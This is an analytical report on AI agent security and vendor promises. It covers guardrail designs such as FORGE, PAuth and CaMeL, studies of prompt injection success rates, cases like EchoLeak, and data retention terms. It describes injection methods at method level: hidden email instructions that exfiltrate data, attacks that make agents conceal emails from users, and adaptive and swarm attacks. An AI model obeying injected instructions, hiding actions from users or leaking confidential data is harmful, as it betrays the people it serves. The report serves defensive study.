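FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted content and sensitive data. Further rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along the links in the graph, so the agent can't remove them by summarising the file first. The email has both labels, so FORGE blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent, which may try something else. An email based only on a public document would go through.

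Palumbo and colleagues first compared FORGE with a prompt that told the agent not to leak data. The agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials with only the prompt, but never with FORGE. They then ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. In this test, the agent received reminders of the user's original request both with and without FORGE. Adding FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 83.7% to 62.5%. The agent in this test ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the figures for current agents may differ. The section on promises about vulnerabilities covers how well such defences withstand determined attackers.

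FORGE guarantees that an agent obeys the rules only if every relevant action passes through its checks and the facts it records are accurate. It does not check an action that reaches the network by another route. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the rules are right, so FORGE will permit the subscription renewal if the rules do.

### Objections

One objection is that nobody can write good task limits in advance. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a request to pay a quarter of one bank balance from another account. The right amount isn't known until the agent looks up the balance, so no fixed permission can specify it. In their system, PAuth, each bank or shop works out from the user's request what call to expect. If the balance is $400, PAuth allows a payment of $100 but blocks one of $101. In their tests, it accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 malicious calls.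 But PAuth assumes that the request is unambiguous, unlike "sort out the overdue invoices", and every participating service would have to support it.

Noyan tried to automate the limits with a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The test used 15 permissions, weighted by risk, at an invented company. Limiting permissions by role removed 27.9% of the exposure an agent would have with every permission, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%. However, the model withheld a necessary permission in about one task in five, and those mistakes count as successes in the 84.4%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should make this mistake in fewer than one task in ten.

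This objection is strongest against general assistants, whose next task is hard to predict. An invoice agent does much the same work each week, so a company can write the agent's limits once and correct them as exceptions arise. A single rule allowing the agent to pay only against an approved purchase order would probably have stopped the renewal.

Another objection is that people stop reading approval requests when they receive too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that users had switched approvals off in 80 of them. Another 31 problems arose partly because prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or fatigue, so a vendor shouldn't treat repeated approval as consent to the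 same action in future.

Yan's experiment shows that user approval can be a weak safeguard even in a short session. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked only 60% of the excessive ones. Another group, which first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, blocked about 40%. This was largely because 81% of their rules were "ask", and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A finance department might take more care than these consumers, who had no money at stake, but it would also have far more than 18 actions to approve.

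The remedy is to ask for human approval less often and to block more actions outright. In Yan's study, the "never" rules stopped every action they covered. Approval can then be kept for a few serious actions, and each request should show the action's effect, such as "signs a 12-month contract", rather than just the tool name. Even this may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the facts that make an action dangerous can lie in earlier steps.

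Tight limits can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. FORGE's result on AgentDojo supports this, and a stricter set of rules in the same test cut the completion rate to 33.2%. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push staff towards unsupervised tools and leave the company less safe.

But the effect on performance depends on the work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service, with rules that encoded the airline's own policies on matters such as cancellations and baggage. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one of the three models did slightly worse. An agent that cancels a ticket against policy has failed at its job, so blocking the cancellation and explaining why gives it a chance to recover. Limits seem to hurt performance least where a business already has written rules for the work, and many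 companies will want to use agents there first.

### What the vendor can promise and what the customer must set

A vendor can promise to give each agent its own identity, make credentials expire within a stated time, check every action outside the model, and refuse any action that no rule permits. It can also promise that each approval covers one exact action and that revocation reaches queued and delegated work within a set time, such as five minutes. These controls depend on ordinary code, so the vendor can test them and keep its promises even when the model misbehaves.

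Only the customer can decide which suppliers the agent may pay, how much it may spend, and who may sign a contract, because the vendor can't know what the customer's task is. OpenAI likewise says that when agents run on a provider's platform, the provider must protect and enforce the access it supplies, while the customer chooses what to grant and when to require approval. That division suits OpenAI, which is such a provider, but on this point it is hard to see an alternative.

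Vendors still strongly influence the customer's part, because they choose the default settings and many customers will leave them unchanged. By default, an invoice agent could be unable to pay anyone until the customer sets a limit, or it could have all the permissions of the clerk who installed it. A vendor can promise the safer default, much as signers of the Secure by Design pledge promise to reduce default passwords. It can also promise that any new powers an update gives a tool, such as changing records it could previously only read, will stay off until the customer has reviewed them.

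With these in place, a vendor could strengthen its promise that only authorised users can reach the payment function. It could promise instead that the agent cannot make a payment outside the customer's limits, whatever the model outputs. The promise would cover only payments that pass through the vendor's checks. If the customer also gives the agent a password to the company's bank account, the agent can make payments that bypass those checks.

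## Promises to find and fix vulnerabilities

Checks outside the model limit the damage a deceived agent can do. Customers also expect the vendor to fix whatever allowed the deception. Most vendors promise to accept reports of flaws from outside researchers, publish serious flaws in the CVE catalogue, and release patches within a set time, perhaps 30 days for a critical flaw. Signers of CISA's pledge also promise to work on removing whole classes of flaw.

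These promises suit ordinary software. Suppose a billing website lets customers read each other's invoices by changing a number in the page's address. An engineer can find the function that doesn't check who is asking, add the check, and confirm that changing the number no longer works. If the engineer repeats that test before every later release, the flaw stays fixed.

Agents have flaws of this kind too, as the OpenClaw case showed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes two that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. A prompt injection could run unauthorised code because of how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls. That fault was in the harness, where an engineer can correct it, so the promise to patch applies here too. The model's susceptibility to prompt injection is much harder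 to fix.

### Why prompt injection resists repair

People often compare prompt injection to SQL injection because in both, a system treats data as instructions. The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the user's text separately to fill the blank.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Developers can label an email as untrusted or train the model to ignore orders in it, but these methods try to impose a distinction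 that the model doesn't make. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have fixed its compiler, the original confused deputy, by making it check whether the customer had permission to write to the billing file. Because no such fix exists for a model, David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk, and to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

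Even a class of flaw with a complete remedy can last a long time. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. Vendors are now deploying agents widely, though no one has found a comparable remedy for prompt injection.

When someone reports an injection that works, the vendor can still block its wording, though an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. The vendor can also retrain the model. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. Google says it continuously looks for new attacks, inside and outside the company, and improves its defences in response. This work is useful, but it is more like updating a spam filter than patching a flaw, because the next attack may still work.

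### How well defences hold up

Defences that stop old attacks can still fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get round a model's safety rules). Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Typically, a program proposed wordings, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

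Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model keeps following it. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the request doesn't help against one of these adaptive attacks, which presented the malicious task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted.

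Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether the defences could fail, not how much computing an attack would need. Some criminals would give up sooner, but a vendor that tests only fixed attacks still has little basis for a promise about new ones. Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, claims success only against fixed attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, which failed because the attacking program never had a partial success to learn from, and they did not count that failure as evidence of robustness.

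*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. The attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One attack template, with small wording changes, worked in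 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they were trying to trigger, while outsiders would usually have to guess both. But participants had only one message to persuade the agent, and real attackers may have more.

Newer models do better in many tests. The table gives developers' figures from 2026, as reported by VentureBeat (for Claude Opus 4.6), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross (for GPT-6 Sol).

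| Model | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen, safeguards on, 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | General test by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Instructions hidden in outside content | 3.77% |
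| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Instructions hidden in outside content | 2.87% |

The tests differ too much to rank the vendors. Customers should also ask which setting a figure comes from, because Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and most often failed in another. Opus 5's results give the best grounds for optimism. Its attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was lower than the previous model's 5.5%, and no attacks succeeded in the browser tests, so The Decoder suggested that it may have solved the problem there.

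However, an agent can withstand every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one the test didn't include. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Rehberger set up the attack so that ordinary steps towards an innocent request ended in running the attacker's code, without telling the model to do anything harmful. This doesn't refute the browser results, which concern a different kind of agent.

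### When attackers improve

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published the most demanding vendor test so far. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary request and the attacker can add text to the result of one tool call. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is a particular unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. For each scenario, the attackers were sixteen AI agents that worked in pairs, exchanged notes, studied each other's best attempts, and shared a limit of 320 tries.

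Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the test, resisted the first 150 attack attempts in 87 of the scenarios, but all 320 attempts in only 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 in ten scenarios. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and run, each did so in one.

A real product should resist attacks better than this. Google had switched off its defences outside the model, and the planted actions were harmless, so a model's training to avoid harm was little help. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it, with those defences on, and succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 tries at each scenario.

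The most important result for promises about repair is that Argon's resistance to injection depended on which model attacked it. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. When Argon ran the attack against itself, that fell to 87%. A parameterised query keeps working however skilled the attacker is, but a model's resistance to injection can decline without any change to the model, because attackers have obtained a better model to attack with.

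### Why a low failure rate is not a patch

An attack that works once in 200 attempts, as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 did in the competition, may sound close to fixed. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5% and *n* at 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. It passes 50% at 139 attempts. An agent that reads a public support inbox could receive that many malicious emails in an hour, at almost no cost to the sender.

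Real attempts aren't independent. Some targets are much harder than others, and an attacker who keeps varying a bad idea will keep failing. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attack through the computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, success would be nearly certain after 200 of them, but the actual success rate was 78.6%.

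The formula therefore overstates what persistence alone can achieve. But the same lack of independence also helps attackers, because an attack that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded. An attacker can subscribe to the same product as the victim, practise in private, and send only the version that works. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack, but here the failures would all be in the attacker's own account.

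No vendor promises flawless software, and a determined attacker can usually find a way into a conventional product too. But a patch then closes that way in for every customer, and the attacker has to find a different flaw. Prompt injection remains exploitable even though vendors already know about it, so an attacker only needs to find another way to use the same weakness.

### EchoLeak: what Microsoft could fix

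EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a well-known vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a vendor can repair. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. As Cross describes it, an attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it would follow the instructions and send confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft announced in June that it had fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

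An attack like this succeeds only if the outsider's text reaches the model, the model obeys it, the assistant has access to something confidential, and the data has a way out. Preventing any one of these stops the attack, and ordinary code controls most of them. For example, a vendor can prevent an application from automatically loading web addresses that the model writes, since an address can carry stolen data. An engineer can test that fix and expect it to last.

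Microsoft's fix closed one attack chain, but models still sometimes follow instructions in text they should only process. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, cites another Copilot vulnerability, CVE-2026-24299, whose details Rehberger published in May 2026. Tenable, a security company, found three flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, one of which could expose a user's saved information and location. Google fixed all three, but every Gemini model that DeepMind tested in November 2026 still followed planted instructions in some scenarios.

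Repairs may also have to extend beyond the product that was attacked. In simulated environments, OpenAI's testers found injections that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the attack into its emails, files and Slack posts, according to Cross. If this happened in a real company, the vendor could close the original route and still leave working copies of the attack for other agents to read.

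The promise to patch within a set time therefore transfers only in part. It still applies to each reported chain, and Microsoft showed that a vendor can keep it. But each patch protects the customer less than before, because the next chain can start from the same weakness. The promise to remove the whole class of flaw does not transfer, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

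A vendor's deadline for a patch begins only when the vendor accepts that a report describes a vulnerability. Vendors have had to decide whether an agent following instructions on a web page qualifies. Their bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, show what they decided.

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' output because, it said, these were not discrete bugs that it could fix directly. Google launched separate bounty rules for AI products in October 2025. It would pay for injection attacks that changed a victim's account or leaked the victim's data, but not for jailbreaks and other content problems, which Google thought needed long-term work more than individual fixes.

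The distinction is hard to apply consistently. In October 2025, Rehberger reported to Anthropic that a prompt injection could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue outside the scope of its bug bounty. Within days it reversed that decision and said such leaks were in scope. By June 2026, Anthropic listed a live bug bounty among its tests of prompt injection.

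The vendors' reasons are partly convincing. A report that a model misbehaved once in 200 tries gives engineers little to work on, and a company that promised to patch every such case within 30 days would constantly break its promise. Judging reports by their effects also focuses attention on what customers care about, namely leaks and unauthorised actions.

The effect of a prompt injection depends on what the agent is connected to, and the vendor may assess a report using a different setup from the customer's. An injection that makes an agent leave one email out of a summary is a nuisance in a demonstration, but it could be expensive for a company whose contract deadline was in that email. If the vendor classifies the report as a content problem, the patch deadline doesn't apply. A customer who relies on the patch deadline should find out whether it covers an injection that makes the agent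 act outside its task, even if no data leaks.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act limits vendors' control over the definition. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including remote processing that the product needs to work. The Act would normally cover an agent installed on a laptop or phone, along with the vendor's cloud service behind it. It generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a web browser.

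Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026, and most other duties from December 11, 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a policy for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders, remedy vulnerabilities without delay, and provide security updates throughout a support period that is normally at least five years.

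The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, this covers prompt injection, because the definition doesn't require faulty code and models can fairly be described as susceptible to injected instructions. That would create a difficulty, because the Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and every vendor of agents knows about prompt injection.

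Regulators are unlikely to conclude that the Act bans agents. The Act ties this requirement to the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks, and it separately requires designs that limit the impact of an incident. A vendor could therefore argue that an injection is not exploitable in practice if it can't make the agent take a harmful action. That argument is much stronger for an agent with tight limits than for one that can read everything and email anyone.

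The duty to provide updates is also hard to apply to models. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features, so that customers can accept a fix without other changes. A vendor can do this for the harness. But if the update is a retrained model, its other behaviour may change too, and a customer may have to retest the agent's work before accepting the update.

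### Designs that limit the harm

If the model will sometimes be fooled, the vendor can try to limit the resulting harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers train models to resist attacks, use attack detectors, and add fixed controls outside the model's reasoning, such as tool restrictions that no text can override. It advises against relying on detection alone.

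The brief also describes a rule of thumb about three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak needed all three. An agent with only two is much safer, so a company might let its email agent read everything but write only to approved addresses. But many useful tasks need all three. For example, an agent that answers customers' complaints must read strangers' messages, look up accounts and write back.

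CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to allow such tasks while controlling how data moves between steps. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from a supplier called Dana:

1. A first model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts those two details. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
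3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks this record against the company's rules. A rule might allow payments only to accounts on an approved list, in which case a false account number from the email would fail the check.

An instruction hidden in the email to forward the customer list has no effect, because the program was complete before either model read the email. This works much like a parameterised query, where outside text can supply a value but can't change the command. FORGE, by contrast, lets the agent revise its plan after reading untrusted text.

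In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL, the defence they designed, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That drop is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is. As with FORGE, though, the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules.

The design also can't prevent every kind of deception. If Dana's email states the wrong amount and the rules allow it, the payment goes through. A summary of a dishonest document may still be dishonest. The agent can't fully plan some requests in advance, such as "do whatever the client asks in this email", because the steps depend on the untrusted text. Vendors would have to refuse such requests, ask a person to approve the steps, or accept the risk of a less protected agent.

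For work that fits this kind of design, the old promise to fix vulnerabilities is meaningful again. If a payment gets past the approved list, the fault is in the interpreter or the rule, and an engineer can find it and test a fix. A vendor could reasonably promise to treat every such payment as a vulnerability and to patch the cause within 30 days. It could not make the same promise about an email that misleads the model about how much the company owes.

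## Promises about customer data

A vendor that can't guarantee what its agent will do can still control what its own staff and servers do with the customer's data. Business customers usually want the vendor to encrypt the data, keep it separate from other customers' data, delete it on time, not train models on it, and name the subcontractors that process it.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents to businesses, address most of these points in public documents. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *API and data retention* is undated but covers Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's latest models. Customers can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed version, in which case Amazon or Google processes the data under its own terms. Two companies that use the same model may therefore receive different promises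 about their data.

### Training, encryption and subcontractors

Conventional software vendors store, process and return customer data. *What Makes AI Vendor Deals Different*, a guide for company lawyers by the law firm Ward and Smith, points out that an AI vendor may also want to train models on the data, and that models can memorise and repeat personal details.

Both vendors promise not to train on business data without permission. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API (the interface through which customers' own programs call its models) since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opted in. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends that default to the business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic promises that retained data is "never used for model training without your express permission". Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can give permission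 by switching on Development Partner Mode, so a customer has reason to check which administrators can change that setting.

OpenAI encrypts stored data with AES-256, a standard cipher, and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or higher. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys, but not with every product. The Assistants interface, for example, returns an error if they try. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompts and outputs that its coding agent, Claude Code, sends over the network are encrypted in transit but "not encrypted at rest". Customers therefore need to check that a promise of encryption covers the agent they use.

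A subcontractor that processes personal data for the vendor is a subprocessor. OpenAI publishes a list of its subprocessors and tells customers when the list changes. Customers have 30 days to object to a new subprocessor. If OpenAI and the customer can't resolve the objection, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* gives customers 15 days to object and treats silence as consent. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept responsibility for what their subprocessors do, within their contracts' limits on liability.

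Promises about customer data apply to agents almost unchanged, because they concern storage and the vendor's own conduct. For example, Anthropic's staff decide whether session transcripts go into a training set, and nothing an agent does at a customer's company changes that. Similarly, a vendor has to add a new hosting company to its list of subprocessors whether that company hosts a payroll program or an agent.

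### How long vendors keep agents' data

The strictest retention promise is zero data retention, under which the vendor stores no prompts or responses once it has answered a request. This suits a program that asks one question and uses the answer. An agent that works for hours needs a record of what it has done so far, and if that record is on the vendor's servers, the vendor is retaining data. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore exclude their hosted agents from zero retention, according to their documentation.

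| Vendor | Feature | Zero retention available? | What the vendor stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ordinary model requests | Yes, with approval | Otherwise, logs for detecting abuse, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Agents | No | Content, until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic | Ordinary model requests | Yes, except for the strongest models | Nothing under zero retention |
| Anthropic | Managed Agents | No | Session transcripts, until the customer deletes them |
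| Anthropic | Code execution | No | Files and other working data, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Connector for outside tools | No | Data covered by its standard retention policy |
| Anthropic | Memory tool | Yes | Nothing, because the customer stores the memory |

A customer can use a feature that zero retention doesn't cover without noticing. If one of the customer's developers adds code execution to a program, Anthropic's API accepts the request and stores the data under that feature's rules. For customers with accounts set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. Anthropic could offer the same block to customers with zero retention, which would protect them better than a table in the documentation.

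Preview versions come with even weaker promises. For beta services, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, give no warranty that content "will be secure or not lost or damaged". Anthropic excludes beta products from zero retention unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer.

Products that employees use directly often keep data for much longer. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), updated in May 2026, says ChatGPT Enterprise saves chats indefinitely unless the user deletes them or the company sets a limit, which must be at least 90 days. For customers that use its compliance interface, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines for six years by default. A customer may want long retention because a transcript can show what an agent did and why.

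In 2026, Anthropic also narrowed zero retention for customers that already had it. Since June 9, it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The clause in its terms "supersedes any modified retention commitments", including zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards. By default, its staff can't read the stored data, but approved reviewers may see conversations that automated systems flag. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

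Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company announced safeguards it considers equivalent to zero retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans for misuse and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the Covered Models in the meantime.

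Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had instead promised to continue zero retention, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It also previewed a similar monitoring system that would send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. But OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after written notice. Either vendor can therefore withdraw zero retention from the models a customer most wants without breaking its promises. A customer that depends on zero retention should ask for a contract term that also covers future models.

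### Searches that ignore permissions

SaaS vendors usually serve many customers, called tenants, from the same servers. Tenant isolation means no tenant can reach another's data. OpenAI promises to protect business data from "unauthorized access" but doesn't specifically promise tenant isolation. The closest clause in its data processing addendum covers personal data under California law and, with some exceptions, bars OpenAI from combining one customer's data with data from other sources. Anthropic describes separation for one agent feature, Claude Code in the cloud, which works on a copy of the customer's code in an isolated virtual machine.

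An ordinary database can isolate each tenant's data by labeling every record with a tenant ID and filtering each query by that ID. Agents often find documents through retrieval-augmented generation. The system cuts documents into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the text that the model reads. These steps don't check who may see a passage, so a search of a shared store can return a passage from another tenant's document because it is the best match.

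Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the missing check as a formula. When user *u* makes a query *q*, a secure search returns only these documents:

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

*D* is the shared collection, *d* is a document in it, *θ* is the minimum relevance, and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval applies only the relevance condition.

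Arceo and Narsing tested the permission check in OGX, an open-source system for running agents. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 invented documents each, on partly overlapping topics. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant searched for another tenant's documents. The check reduced the share of probes that returned at least one unauthorised passage from 98–100% to zero. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, which is negligible when the model takes several seconds to answer.

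The experiment confirms that ranking by relevance doesn't protect data by itself, but the figures don't mean that commercial services leak on this scale. The probes asked for forbidden documents with no check to block them, so leaks were almost certain. Another 90 probes contained hostile instructions, such as demands to ignore the rules. Between 62% and 80% of these retrieved another tenant's data without the check, and none did with it. The check keeps forbidden passages from reaching the model, so the model can't reveal them.

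Where the check runs also matters. In one version of the test, the customer's program ran the agent and called the protected search, and nothing leaked. But an attacker who took over that program could call an unprotected search instead. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend running both the agent and the check on the server, although this roughly halved how many requests the system could handle under heavy load.

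The system should also apply the check during the search. If it first picks the best matches from everyone's documents and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have nothing left. In a store of 50,000 passages, a system that filtered afterwards leaked nothing but found only 0.2% of the passages it should have. An agent that relied on it would have been nearly useless.

A vendor can therefore keep a promise of tenant isolation for agents by adding a permission check to every search. But the promise only covers separation between companies, and the three departments in this experiment could all belong to one company. If that company gives an agent a single index of all its files, the agent may show legal papers to someone in finance without breaking the vendor's promise. To prevent this, the index must keep the permissions of the original files, and the agent must search with the permissions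 of the person asking. Arceo and Narsing raise a similar concern about tools, which agents may call with their own credentials, but they did not measure how often this exposes data.

### Memory as a store of data

An agent can also lose a document's permissions when it saves notes on what it has read. Suppose a personnel director asks an agent to check a redundancy plan, and the agent saves a note that the Leeds office will close in May. A week later, a manager in Leeds asks the same agent to plan the summer rota, and the harness adds the note to the text the model reads. The manager never had permission to open the plan, but its restrictions don't apply to the note.

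Arceo and Narsing describe a similar problem within long conversations, where material accumulates and the system does not recheck whether the current user may see it. They recommend separate storage for each tenant and a new permission check at every turn, but they did not test how well this works in their experiments. In the Leeds example, the note would also have to inherit the plan's permissions. Separating the vendor's customers would not be enough, since the director and the manager work for the same company.

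Promises to delete data have the same weakness. If the company deletes the redundancy plan, the note remains unless the system has recorded where it came from. Anthropic's memory tool leaves storage to the customer, who therefore controls the note but also has to find it. With Managed Agents, the customer must also delete the session transcript. A vendor can still keep a promise to delete customer data when the contract ends, because it can erase everything at once, but it is much harder to promise that deleting one document will remove everything an agent learned from it.

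A ban on training would not have stopped the agent from using what it had learned from a confidential document to help someone else, because this required no change to the model. Customers should therefore make sure that promises about isolation and deletion explicitly mention agent memory.

### Connected tools as recipients

A vendor's list of subprocessors covers the companies it hires, but not the tools that customers connect. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer that enables an outside app authorises and instructs OpenAI to send the app the relevant parts of the customer's content. The app's maker then handles the data under its own terms, and OpenAI is "not responsible for App Data" after that unless OpenAI owns the app.

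This is consistent with OpenAI's promise in its data processing addendum to process personal data only on the customer's instructions. Those instructions include the customer's settings, so enabling an app counts as an instruction to share data with it.

Anthropic's zero-retention promise doesn't cover outside tools, and neither does OpenAI's option to keep data in a chosen region. Even reading a web page can disclose information, because the web address an agent requests can contain a client's name or a search term. Anthropic warns that website publishers may keep these addresses.

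Conventional SaaS products also send data to outside apps, but a programmer usually decides in advance which fields to send, such as a name and an order number. An agent composes each request itself, and may include a paragraph from a medical record because it seems relevant. Vendors can still keep their promise to disclose subprocessors, but customers learn less from it about where their data may go. Customers also need a list of connected tools and a limit on what each one may receive.

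### A confidential file sent by a permitted route

Suppose a vendor keeps every promise described so far. A sales manager asks an agent to send a prospective client everything they need to make a decision. The agent has permission to read the company's sales folder and to email this client. Without any prompt injection or other attack, it attaches the product brochure and an internal sheet showing the lowest price the company would accept.

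The vendor's encryption worked, and none of the vendor's other customers gained access to the sheet. The vendor did not keep the sheet too long or train on it, and the client who received it is not a subprocessor.

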